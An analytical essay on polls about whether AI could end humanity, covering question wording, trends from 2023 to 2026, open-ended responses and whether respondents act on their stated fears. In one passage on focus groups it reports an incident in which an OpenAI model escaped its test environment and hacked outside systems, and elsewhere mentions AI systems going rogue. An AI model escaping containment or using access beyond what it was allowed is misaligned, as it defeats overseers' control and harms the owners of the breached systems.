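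"Risk" combines how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In Benthall's formula, even a small probability makes a large risk when every life is at stake. A respondent who thinks this way can call a 2% chance of extinction significant, while one who uses "risk" to mean only probability will call it very small. They answer differently even though they agree on how likely extinction is.

"Concerned" has the same problem. It also describes a feeling, so a person's answer may reflect how cheerful or anxious they are rather than how likely they think the danger is. The answer also doesn't show which danger the person is concerned about. In Quinnipiac's own poll, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting by themselves.

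Concern about AI ending humanity doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with AI. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that at the end of 2024 YouGov found 36% concerned overall, but 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Younger people use AI more and also worry more about extinction in general, which could account for some of this. People also sometimes overstate how much they know about AI.

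### What pollsters learned about wording in 2023

On April 3, 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. YouGov had first asked them whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then about the six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter, quoting the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

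Critics on social media objected that the earlier questions had primed people to be afraid. YouGov accepted some of the criticism and ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the ones about extinction. The new poll began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI with eight other threats, and let people say that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, which 10% did. The share who were concerned was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

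This is reassuring about the original figure, but less so than it looks, because YouGov made all the changes at once and they could have cancelled out. Removing the letter's frightening phrase should have lowered concern, while asking people to think about nuclear war and the end of the human race just beforehand might have raised it. To learn what each change did, YouGov would have had to split its respondents at random and alter one thing at a time.

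The firm tested the wording of its question on the pause by randomly splitting respondents into thirds. Among those who saw only the question, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% among those who saw the original version, which included the technology leaders' warning, and 60% among those who also read the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks. The firm concluded that the wording had little effect. But with about 330 people in each group, a four-point difference could easily be chance, so the poll could have missed a real effect of that size.

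In the first poll, 69% supported a pause. The second poll, a week later and with slightly different people, used the same wording and found 61% support. That drop was larger than the differences between the three wordings tested side by side. It is also surprising, because the question in the second poll came after a long series about human extinction, which one would expect to increase support for a pause. Perhaps the news of the open letter was already fading.

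The answers to the second poll were also logically inconsistent. Before it named any causes, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned when it named nuclear weapons as the cause. Everyone in the second group should also be in the first. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of finding a detailed story more probable than a general one that includes it. The survey of AI researchers later that year showed the same pattern.

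YouGov's list also lets readers compare the 46 percent who were concerned about AI with concern about other threats. AI came fifth of nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. One American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about every item, including aliens. Readers of a poll about AI alone can't tell how many respondents would say yes to anything.

Changing the answer scale can affect results much more than changing a question's position in the survey. In early June 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,407 American adults about it. The group estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

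Americans' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 26%. The median was 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%. About 13% of people would say exactly zero. A journalist could truthfully report that Americans put the chance at one in four, or that the typical American puts it at 1 in 100. Rethink Priorities warned against both and recommended showing how the answers were distributed.

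An earlier survey by the group offered words instead of numbers as answers, and an estimated 66% of the public chose "not at all likely". The two results are very hard to reconcile, because if 66% think extinction is not at all likely and 50% give it a chance of 15% or more, at least 16% of the public must hold both views. Opinion might have shifted between the surveys, but the group's other measure, worry about AI in daily life, had hardly changed since April. Perhaps many people have no probability in mind until a pollster asks for one, and then choose a number that feels suitably modest.

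The poll also shows that a person's agreement with the statement is a poor guide to their forecast. A majority supported the statement, although the most common estimate of the chance of extinction was about 1%.

### Has opinion changed since 2023?

In April 2023, 46% of people polled were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, while in September 2026, 73% were concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival. These figures can't be used to measure a change in opinion because the polls asked different questions.

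YouGov has asked several times whether AI could end humanity. It first asked in a large April poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more results.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
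| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | Adults | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in the year and a half after the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the open letter was in the news. It then regained most of that loss. In June 2025 it was no higher than in the spring of 2023, though AI had improved greatly.

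The later rebound of six points is only slightly larger than the likely margin of error. The June 2025 poll had a margin of about four points. If the March poll's was similar, the margin on the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. Responses to a second question in the same polls make the rebound more believable. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March and 47% in June. By the following spring it had leveled off at 46%, according to YouGov (2026).

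YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares poll results from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives was nearly unchanged, going from 45% to 44%.

A rough national estimate can be made by assuming that liberals are about a quarter of adults and conservatives about a third. If nobody in between changed, the liberals' 19-point rise would add a little over four points to the national figure. If everyone in between moved as much as the liberals did, the national figure would rise by about 12 points. Asking the same question both times would therefore probably show a rise of between 4 and 12 points since 2023, with about half of Americans now concerned. The rise in the headlines is 27 points, so at least half of it comes from a change of question.

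The political split is new. In August 2023, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats said AI could threaten humanity's existence, with the Republican share slightly higher. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's, though "almost certain" was equally common in both groups. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a wider gap for AI risks of all kinds, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious. By then, Trump had dismissed the warnings and Sanders had adopted them. Once politicians take sides, some people answer a question about extinction partly to show which side they support.

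Other repeated survey questions don't mention survival, but they help show whether the public mood has changed as much as headlines imply. The results differ on when attitudes changed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern about AI in daily life has grown over the years. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and became less positive only in 2026.

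The Annenberg study is the best of these checks because it went back to the same people, 1,241 of whom answered again four months after the first wave. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, a drop that chance could easily have produced. The study was able to detect larger changes, since it found that opposition to new data centers near people's homes rose by 12 points over the same months. The correlation between a person's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, so a fair number of people had changed their answers in both directions even though the overall share barely changed.

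Both waves came before Coxon's thread. The most useful evidence of what happened afterward is a little-noticed result from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent said more harm, little changed from March, although by then millions had read that AI might kill them. Either the warnings hadn't moved many people or, just as plausibly, people separate their views about human extinction from their views about daily life.

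Polls since then have mostly asked about the speed and control of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from October in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question is close to the danger Christiano describes, but a person can want AI kept under control without thinking that we might lose control of it.

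YouGov had been tracking what Britons see as threats to human survival for six years when ChatGPT arrived. Its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden ten-point rise in people naming AI as a top threat. This was a real change in opinion, and it came during the first wave of warnings. After the September 2026 warnings, YouGov found that *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, but this broader worry can include jobs as well as survival.

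## What people have in mind when they name AI as a danger

Suppose two people tell a pollster that AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity. One imagines a superintelligence taking over the world, and the other imagines a dictator with a fleet of drones. Their answers are recorded as the same. A closed question can't distinguish them, because the pollster chooses the danger and how to describe it, and respondents say only how likely they think it is or how much it worries them.

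An open-ended question asks respondents to name a danger in their own words. Someone who names AI without a prompt already had the idea in mind, and their wording gives some clue to what that idea is. But most answers are short, and people leave out things they would readily agree to if someone mentioned them. Researchers also have to sort the answers into categories before they can report a percentage.

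Researchers make answers countable by coding them, which means drawing up a list of categories and assigning each answer to one or more. But a category can combine concerns that respondents would have kept apart. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of online posts, has a category for "autonomy and sense of control". It includes posts about humans dying out because of AI, posts about humans living under total technological domination, and posts asking whether embarrassing chats ever disappear, so a percentage for that category would count all three together.

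Coding survey answers can also divide one fear between two categories. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open-ended question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the 3,718 who answered named existential risk, which the team presents as a corrective to the attention that subject gets. But another 4% came under "alignment and control", including someone who worried about making high-stakes decisions with AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests". A researcher who feared losing control to AI could have been counted in either category. Each answer could receive up to three codes, so the two groups may overlap, and together they make up between 4% and 7% of respondents.

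The question was also only about each researcher's biggest worry, so the 3% is not the share who think extinction is possible. A researcher who gave extinction a 5% chance might still worry most about misinformation.

Anthropic used different categories when it had a version of its AI model, Claude, interview 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. In *What 81,000 people want from AI*, "existential risk" covers uncontrollable or misaligned AI as well as extinction, and 6.7% of the users raised it. Another category, "autonomy and agency", came up in 21.9% of interviews. It includes AI making decisions without oversight, which is how gradual disempowerment would begin, but also people becoming passive and companies forcing them to use AI. Claude also classified the responses, and everyone in the sample had already chosen to use it.

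### Which dangers people list without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that follows public awareness of the danger, has surveyed Americans five times since December 2022. It asks them to list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It recruits 300 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It counts anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" as "aware", but not someone who mentions only "technology".

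The share who were aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. In the latest survey, from 2026, it reached 34%. The group thinks this may be because AI was improving faster and news outlets heavily covered AI systems that went rogue that summer.

With 300 people in each survey, chance could easily produce a gap of up to seven points between the last two results, so the ten-point rise is probably real, at least among the kind of people who take surveys on Prolific. The rise from 12% to 15% could be noise. The Existential Risk Observatory itself says the 34% isn't very meaningful on its own, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves.

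The survey also uses "aware" loosely. Someone who lists "robots" third, after nuclear war and climate change, counts as aware even if they are only thinking of a film, while someone who knows the argument for extinction well but thinks three other dangers are more likely counts as unaware. The answers don't show whether the person imagines an AI acting by itself or a general who lets it launch missiles.

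Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in Britain in the summer of 2024, with a larger sample of 1,452 adults, and weighted the results to match the population. Respondents listed the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers, and people checked its work. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 9% of British adults would name AI and 58% would name climate change.

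In 2023, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, so the two polls give a rough comparison of open and closed questions.

| Cause of extinction | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 | Named without a list, Rethink Priorities, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
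| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 17% | 9% |

YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each, while almost everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three. That should make YouGov's percentages lower, and they are lower for climate change, pandemics and asteroids. But YouGov's percentage for AI is higher, with nearly twice as many people picking it from a list as naming it unprompted. YouGov's percentage for nuclear war is also higher, but Rethink Priorities coded answers that just said "war" separately. When Rethink Priorities combined all kinds of war and weapons of mass destruction, 75% of its respondents had named at least one, which put war ahead of climate change.

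Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations for the gap on AI. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, in which case seeing AI on a pollster's list would reassure them that it is an acceptable answer.

An earlier American poll gives slight support to the idea that people underreport their fears about AI. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. It also asked people to guess how many other Americans thought so, because someone embarrassed to admit a belief may still say that others hold it. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%. However, people might overestimate how frightened others are.

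The same poll asked 2,444 adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42% of adults would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last of the five specific causes listed. Yet 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within fifty years, so at least 18% took the danger from AI fairly seriously but considered something else more likely.

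This affects political comparisons. In that poll, 6% of Republicans put AI first, compared with 3% of Democrats, and in Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform tended to be the most likely to name it. Both groups were also less likely to name climate change, which left more of them to name something else. YouGov's 2026 figures, in which liberals are more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity, don't have this problem, because respondents didn't have to choose AI over other threats.

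### Why some people reject the extinction statement

A majority of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement when Rethink Priorities polled them. To learn why the minority disagreed, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents whether they agreed and why, then categorized the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the share of those 342 who mentioned each reason, and an answer could contain several.

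| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Which claim the reason addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | That AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | That AI could kill everyone |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | That the danger is close |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | That AI could kill everyone |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | That AI is bad overall |
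| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | That AI could kill everyone |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% | That AI could kill everyone |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | That AI could kill everyone |

At most 40.7% of those who disagreed, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, wrote that AI couldn't or wouldn't kill everyone. That figure adds up the shares for each reason that rejects the literal claim, so it counts people who gave more than one reason more than once. More people may believe this without having written it, since the coders counted only explicit statements. An answer like "AI is nothing to worry about" didn't count as a denial of extinction.

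The most common reason was an objection to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others thought climate change would kill us first. This objection was more common in the younger half of the group (43.3%) than in the older half (27.8%). Someone who says climate change is more urgent may still think AI could kill everyone, and might well support rules to prevent that.

"Not yet" is harder to classify. One person didn't expect AI to pose an extinction-level threat within the next century, which contradicts most people who issue the warning. But many only pointed out that AI in 2023 was weak. One had trouble getting Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation. Like Eisikovits, they were answering a claim about existing systems that the statement's signers hadn't made.

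Some of those who trusted human control thought a computer could only do what people program it to do, which isn't true of modern AI systems. Others said AI would be safe as long as people handled or regulated it properly. Amodei, who signed the statement, says much the same.

Several people called the warning "extreme", "overblown" or an "exaggeration", but they meant that it was wrong or too strong, not that it was a figure of speech. Only about ten of the 342 mentioned science fiction, and marketing isn't among the themes Rethink Priorities lists. The rhetorical reading is common in commentary but was rare in these responses. However, the responses are from 2023, and people asked about a written statement may respond differently from people who see a post by an AI company employee. Rethink Priorities also cautions that people may not know their real reasons and may make up sensible ones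 when asked.

### AI by itself, or people using it

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even if that group included all of the 33% who were more worried about autonomous agents, at least 40% of adults, more than half of the group, were concerned about survival without seeing autonomous AI as the greater danger. So most people who say they fear for humanity's survival because of AI are probably not thinking mainly of the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

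Many people who agree that "AI will destroy us" may be thinking of a person using AI to cause the destruction, even though the sentence names AI as the destroyer. They haven't necessarily misunderstood the warning, because some of the people who issue it also worry about misuse.

The question asked which danger was worse, so someone who chose humans may also fear autonomous AI. And "harm to humanity" could mean harm that ruins lives but falls far short of extinction. The open-ended studies suggest that it often does. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 11% of those who rated AI's risks as high gave its use for crime or other bad purposes as their main reason. One man described criminals who fake a person's face and voice to steal identities or frame the innocent.

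Other groups also mention misuse more often than AI that is itself dangerous. Anthropic's interviewees raised malicious use about twice as often as existential risk, though malicious use included scams as well as bioweapons. Among the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, 10.6% named malicious use and 9.9% named other misuse. One researcher dismissed the idea of a "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" and worried instead about how people would use much stupider systems.

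### Jobs, war, control and films

When people talk about AI in general, they mostly describe ordinary harms. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults that spring. Asked how they felt about AI, people most commonly worried about the lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes. Pew asked respondents who rated the risks as high for their main reason. They most often said that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), followed by misinformation (18%). Extinction isn't among the four themes Pew describes.

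When Slingshot told respondents that an AI executive had said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% responded with fear or firm opposition. Many spoke about their own work and households. Worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of how Anthropic's interviewees felt about AI overall. A person whose trade is disappearing might well say that AI will destroy everything, and mean it, even if they don't think anyone will die.

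War came up because Slingshot asked about it, and people's answers depended on the question. Most people opposed the use of AI in war when the question was about surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But when the next question described the US military's use of AI to pick more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the most common response was support. Opponents talked about civilian deaths, including the bombing of a girls' school. Both sides were discussing armies that use AI as a weapon, rather than AI systems that fight for themselves.

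"Control" is the word most likely to mislead someone looking for agreement with the warnings. Seventeen percent of those who told Pew that the risks were high gave people's ability to control AI as their main reason. The man Pew quotes to illustrate this answer was complaining that society "will be too slow to regulate" a fast-moving technology, which is a different concern from the loss of control Christiano fears.

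Losing control of AI can also mean that other people control it. Independent Center's *Independent Voters Are Telling Us the Truth About AI* quotes Rochel, a young woman in a focus group of independent voters, who feared that "we will no longer be able to control it" and explained that she meant "the elites running it". Another participant, Daquan, came closer to describing disempowerment when he imagined AI becoming so emotionally intelligent that "it just has us".

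Others may take the question to be about their own habits. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll in which 79% of registered voters felt that they controlled technology and 20% felt that it controlled them. The answers were about the same almost thirty years earlier, before smartphones or chatbots, so they probably have little to do with whether humanity could lose control of AI.

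The Fox poll also asked voters an open-ended question about their feelings on AI. Ten percent said they were afraid of it or that it was dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. Five percent mentioned jobs, 3% AI's potential for abuse and 1% fears from science fiction. The first group's answers are the least informative, because a person who just says "dangerous" could have almost any danger in mind.

People often refer to films in longer conversations about AI, but they don't all mean the same thing by them. In Independent Center's *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?*, Thomas, a 42-year-old Ohioan, used "Terminator" and "I, Robot" as shorthand. His quoted complaint, however, is about fake videos, such as gorillas climbing buildings in Chicago, that leave him unsure what is real.

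In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), many participants in July didn't find the catastrophic risks plausible. The August script added a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and hacked into outside systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They then brought up "2001: A Space Odyssey", "Terminator" and episodes of "Star Trek".

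These people were using films to describe something they had just learned was real, so a reference to "Terminator" doesn't prove that the speaker thinks the danger is imaginary or pictures an army of robots. Engagious's script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted these references.

### What no study has asked

No published study seems to have asked people what they mean when they agree that AI will "destroy humanity". Some researchers have asked people which dangers they associate with AI, and others have asked which causes they associate with extinction. Neither question shows whether someone who agrees with the statement is thinking of death, dictatorship, unemployment or something else.

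Researchers can ask respondents to explain how they understood a question, a method called cognitive interviewing or debriefing. *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?* says that they rarely do this, because it takes so long. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 8.4% on interviews. The empirical studies almost never covered artificial general intelligence, which many of the warnings are about.

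Two projects have used the method on milder questions about AI. In October 2025, the newsletter Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had pictured. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, though some had imagined something abstract or futuristic. Among those who considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the products have more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. People could easily differ as much in how they read "destroy humanity" as they did in how they read this question about products.

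Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025 to test questions for a worldwide poll. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that people generally talked about chatbots when interviewers asked what AI meant to them. The idea that AI could kill everyone must sound stranger to someone who thinks of a chatbot than to someone who thinks of a superintelligence.

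In one of its draft questions, Gallup asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. A South African businessman gave both answers. He was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, and uneasy about what AI would do to jobs in his country. He was also afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us," because it knows how we think and therefore "knows our weaknesses". It is unclear from the published account whether he meant that everyone will die or that AI will ruin people like him.

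## Whether people act as if they believe it

It isn't unusual for a businessman to fear that AI will kill us and also count ChatGPT as an employee. Many people tell pollsters that AI could end humanity, but they keep using it and vote based on other issues. This can make it seem that they don't mean what they say.

In The Argument's poll of registered voters, taken about three months before Coxon's thread, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. By subtraction, about 2% thought extinction likely and listed AI, and about 4% listed AI but didn't think extinction likely.

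| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not say it was likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to how high voters ranked it. The comparison is shaky because the 2% in the first calculation is the difference between two rounded figures and could be anything from 1% to 3%. But even at 3%, eight in nine voters who thought extinction likely ranked two other issues above AI.

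Someone who ranks AI third, behind rent and health care, still cares about it, so the claim in the poll's headline that the 25% "don't care" is an exaggeration.

### Voters' priorities after September

On October 8–12, after Coxon's thread, 35% of 1,119 American adults told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That is almost six times The Argument's 6%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because The Argument counted only each voter's top two issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the Iran war. With AI, these figures add up to 337%, so people named more than three issues on average.

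When voters have to choose the most important issue, few appear to choose AI. In June 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. About a third said the economy. AI had no category of its own, and answers under "other" totaled 6%, though some people who said "economy" may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI. On Election Day in November, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving about three in ten for all other issues. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war topped Gallup's pre-election ranking.

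AI may still have been rising in importance from a low level. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* covers polling in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other. That polling came before September, so Coxon can't have caused the rise.

### Marches, sign-ups and chatbots

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that people's conduct didn't match their answers. In the Yahoo poll where 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The essay concludes that belief in the danger rose after the September warnings, but people didn't change their behaviour to match.

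Two of its main pieces of evidence don't support that conclusion. It measures the response to September's warnings by the size of a march in February. It also points out that AI was missing from the 16 domestic worries in a March Gallup survey, but nobody could have chosen AI because Gallup hadn't listed it.

Protests grew after September but stayed small. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its British director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only two people came to its first British protest in 2023. More than 300 marched through London in February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Organizers put the number at up to 500 in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development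 pause* (2026) reports that nearly 200 marched in San Francisco the next month.

Nine days after Coxon's thread, only about two dozen people came to a rally in San Francisco, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). But on November 21, about a thousand people marched to Downing Street in London, as CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports. That is about three times PauseAI's count for February. By Rethink Priorities' 2024 estimate, nearly five million British adults would name AI among the most likely causes of extinction. If every marcher came from that group, about one in 5,000 of its members marched.

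The size of a march is a poor measure of how many people fear extinction. Hundreds more walked to Downing Street on December 5, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Some carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us" (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). But the organizers' invitation, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and damage to the environment, and doesn't mention extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a PauseAI leader told marchers in London in February that they didn't agree on everything and had come because of safety, labor, art and democracy, among other things. Organizers of an American walkout on October 20 quoted Hubinger's post to recruit people, but the partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to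 Freeze AI* include a nurses' union and a group that campaigns on food and water.

Easier forms of action attracted more people. Tens of thousands joined PauseAI within days of the September warnings, according to Foot, but signing up is free and takes a minute. A donation would be better evidence of commitment, though small campaigns can run without much money from the public. PauseAI UK, for example, cost about £100,000 a year to run in early 2026 and relied on its parent organization for funds.

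People have also threatened to stop using AI, but for other reasons. In early March 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the military, Reddit posts about quitting ChatGPT drew tens of thousands of upvotes. Platformer links the anger to fears of domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The episode suggests that people will at least consider giving up a chatbot when they object to something specific and can easily switch to a rival, though upvotes don't show how many people closed their accounts.

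### Answers that people don't quite mean

One explanation for the gap is that many of the 27% answered carelessly. A quarter of Americans gave YouGov a similar answer about aliens. The two polls asked different questions, but 27% for AI may not be far above the share who would say the same about any threat a pollster named.

People also make up answers when they have no opinion. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50 in surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. The excess disappeared when they offered an explicit scale of options instead of letting people supply any number. They concluded that some people had answered "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, treat these answers as expressions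 of uncertainty rather than estimates of 50%.

Such answers could greatly inflate an average. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 26%. The mean would have been the same if a fifth of respondents had written 50 because they had no idea and the rest had averaged 20% (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26). The Argument reported its result in words rather than as an average, so answers of 50 can't have inflated it in this way, but a voter with no idea might settle on "somewhat likely" for a similar reason.

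A third possibility is expressive responding, in which people show how they feel by giving an answer they don't believe. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, some of his supporters looked at photographs of two crowds and said that his, which was obviously smaller, had more people. Someone furious with technology companies might likewise tell a pollster that AI will end humanity.

Political scientists disagree about how common this is. *Telling the truth about believing the lies?* (Berinsky 2017) describes several experiments designed to discourage expressive answers about political rumors, such as the rumor that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and reports little sign that people had been giving such answers. Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who said the 2020 presidential election was stolen mostly believed it. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of the research, concludes that when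 Democrats and Republicans give different answers about facts, the reason is often something other than a "sincere, considered" difference of belief, though it is hard to establish what. A later review, *Expressive Survey Responding*, calls the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous".

All of this research concerns party politics, and extinction from AI became a partisan subject only recently. Still, it suggests that few of the 27% were lying. But people can answer sincerely without having thought much about the question, and Graham and Yair point out that sincere respondents "may still harbor doubts". Many of these voters had probably never considered the question before, and gave an answer that felt right but they wouldn't have bet much on.

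### Beliefs that don't guide action

Even a firm belief doesn't always affect what a person does. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber distinguished intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. People automatically use intuitive beliefs, such as that a car is coming, when they decide what to do. They hold a reflective belief because of another belief that supports it. A pupil who believes that space is curved because a teacher said so may only half understand the idea and be unable to say what follows from it. Someone who thinks "the experts say AI could kill us all, and they should know" may hold the warning in the same way, defending it in an argument without considering whether it should change how they save for retirement.

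The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen draws a related distinction between factual belief and what he calls religious credence. A factual belief guides someone's actions in every setting and gives way to contrary evidence. Religious credence guides them mainly in certain settings, such as worship, and is much less sensitive to evidence. It also helps them show which group they belong to. If some people's belief in AI doom is a religious credence, it will appear in online arguments and answers to pollsters but not in how they save or vote.

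In 2022, 39% of American adults told Pew Research Center that humanity was living in the end times, but most of them presumably kept up long-term commitments such as mortgages. Some believers do act on the belief. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) studied members of a religious group who expected the world to end on May 21, 2011. The researchers offered them a choice between money before that date and money after it. Members didn't choose to wait even when the researchers raised the later sum, which suggests that they really expected the world to end.

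This kind of test can detect near-certainty, but not the beliefs of most people who warn about AI. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years, close to Hubinger's figure, should value a promise of $100 in ten years at about $90 today, before allowing for interest. Ordinary interest and impatience reduce its value by more than that, so the person's savings would look much like anyone else's. An American in their late fifties has roughly a 10% chance of dying within ten years from ordinary causes, and people of that age still start businesses and plan holidays. Someone can therefore sincerely believe Hubinger's number and still live normally.

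### Too distant, or out of their hands

The 27% who said extinction was likely should have had a much higher probability in mind than Hubinger's. But the question, as Jain reports it, had no deadline. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, more than twice as many Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within fifty years as within ten. A voter who expects extinction in 2070 can sensibly vote based on more immediate concerns, such as this year's grocery prices.

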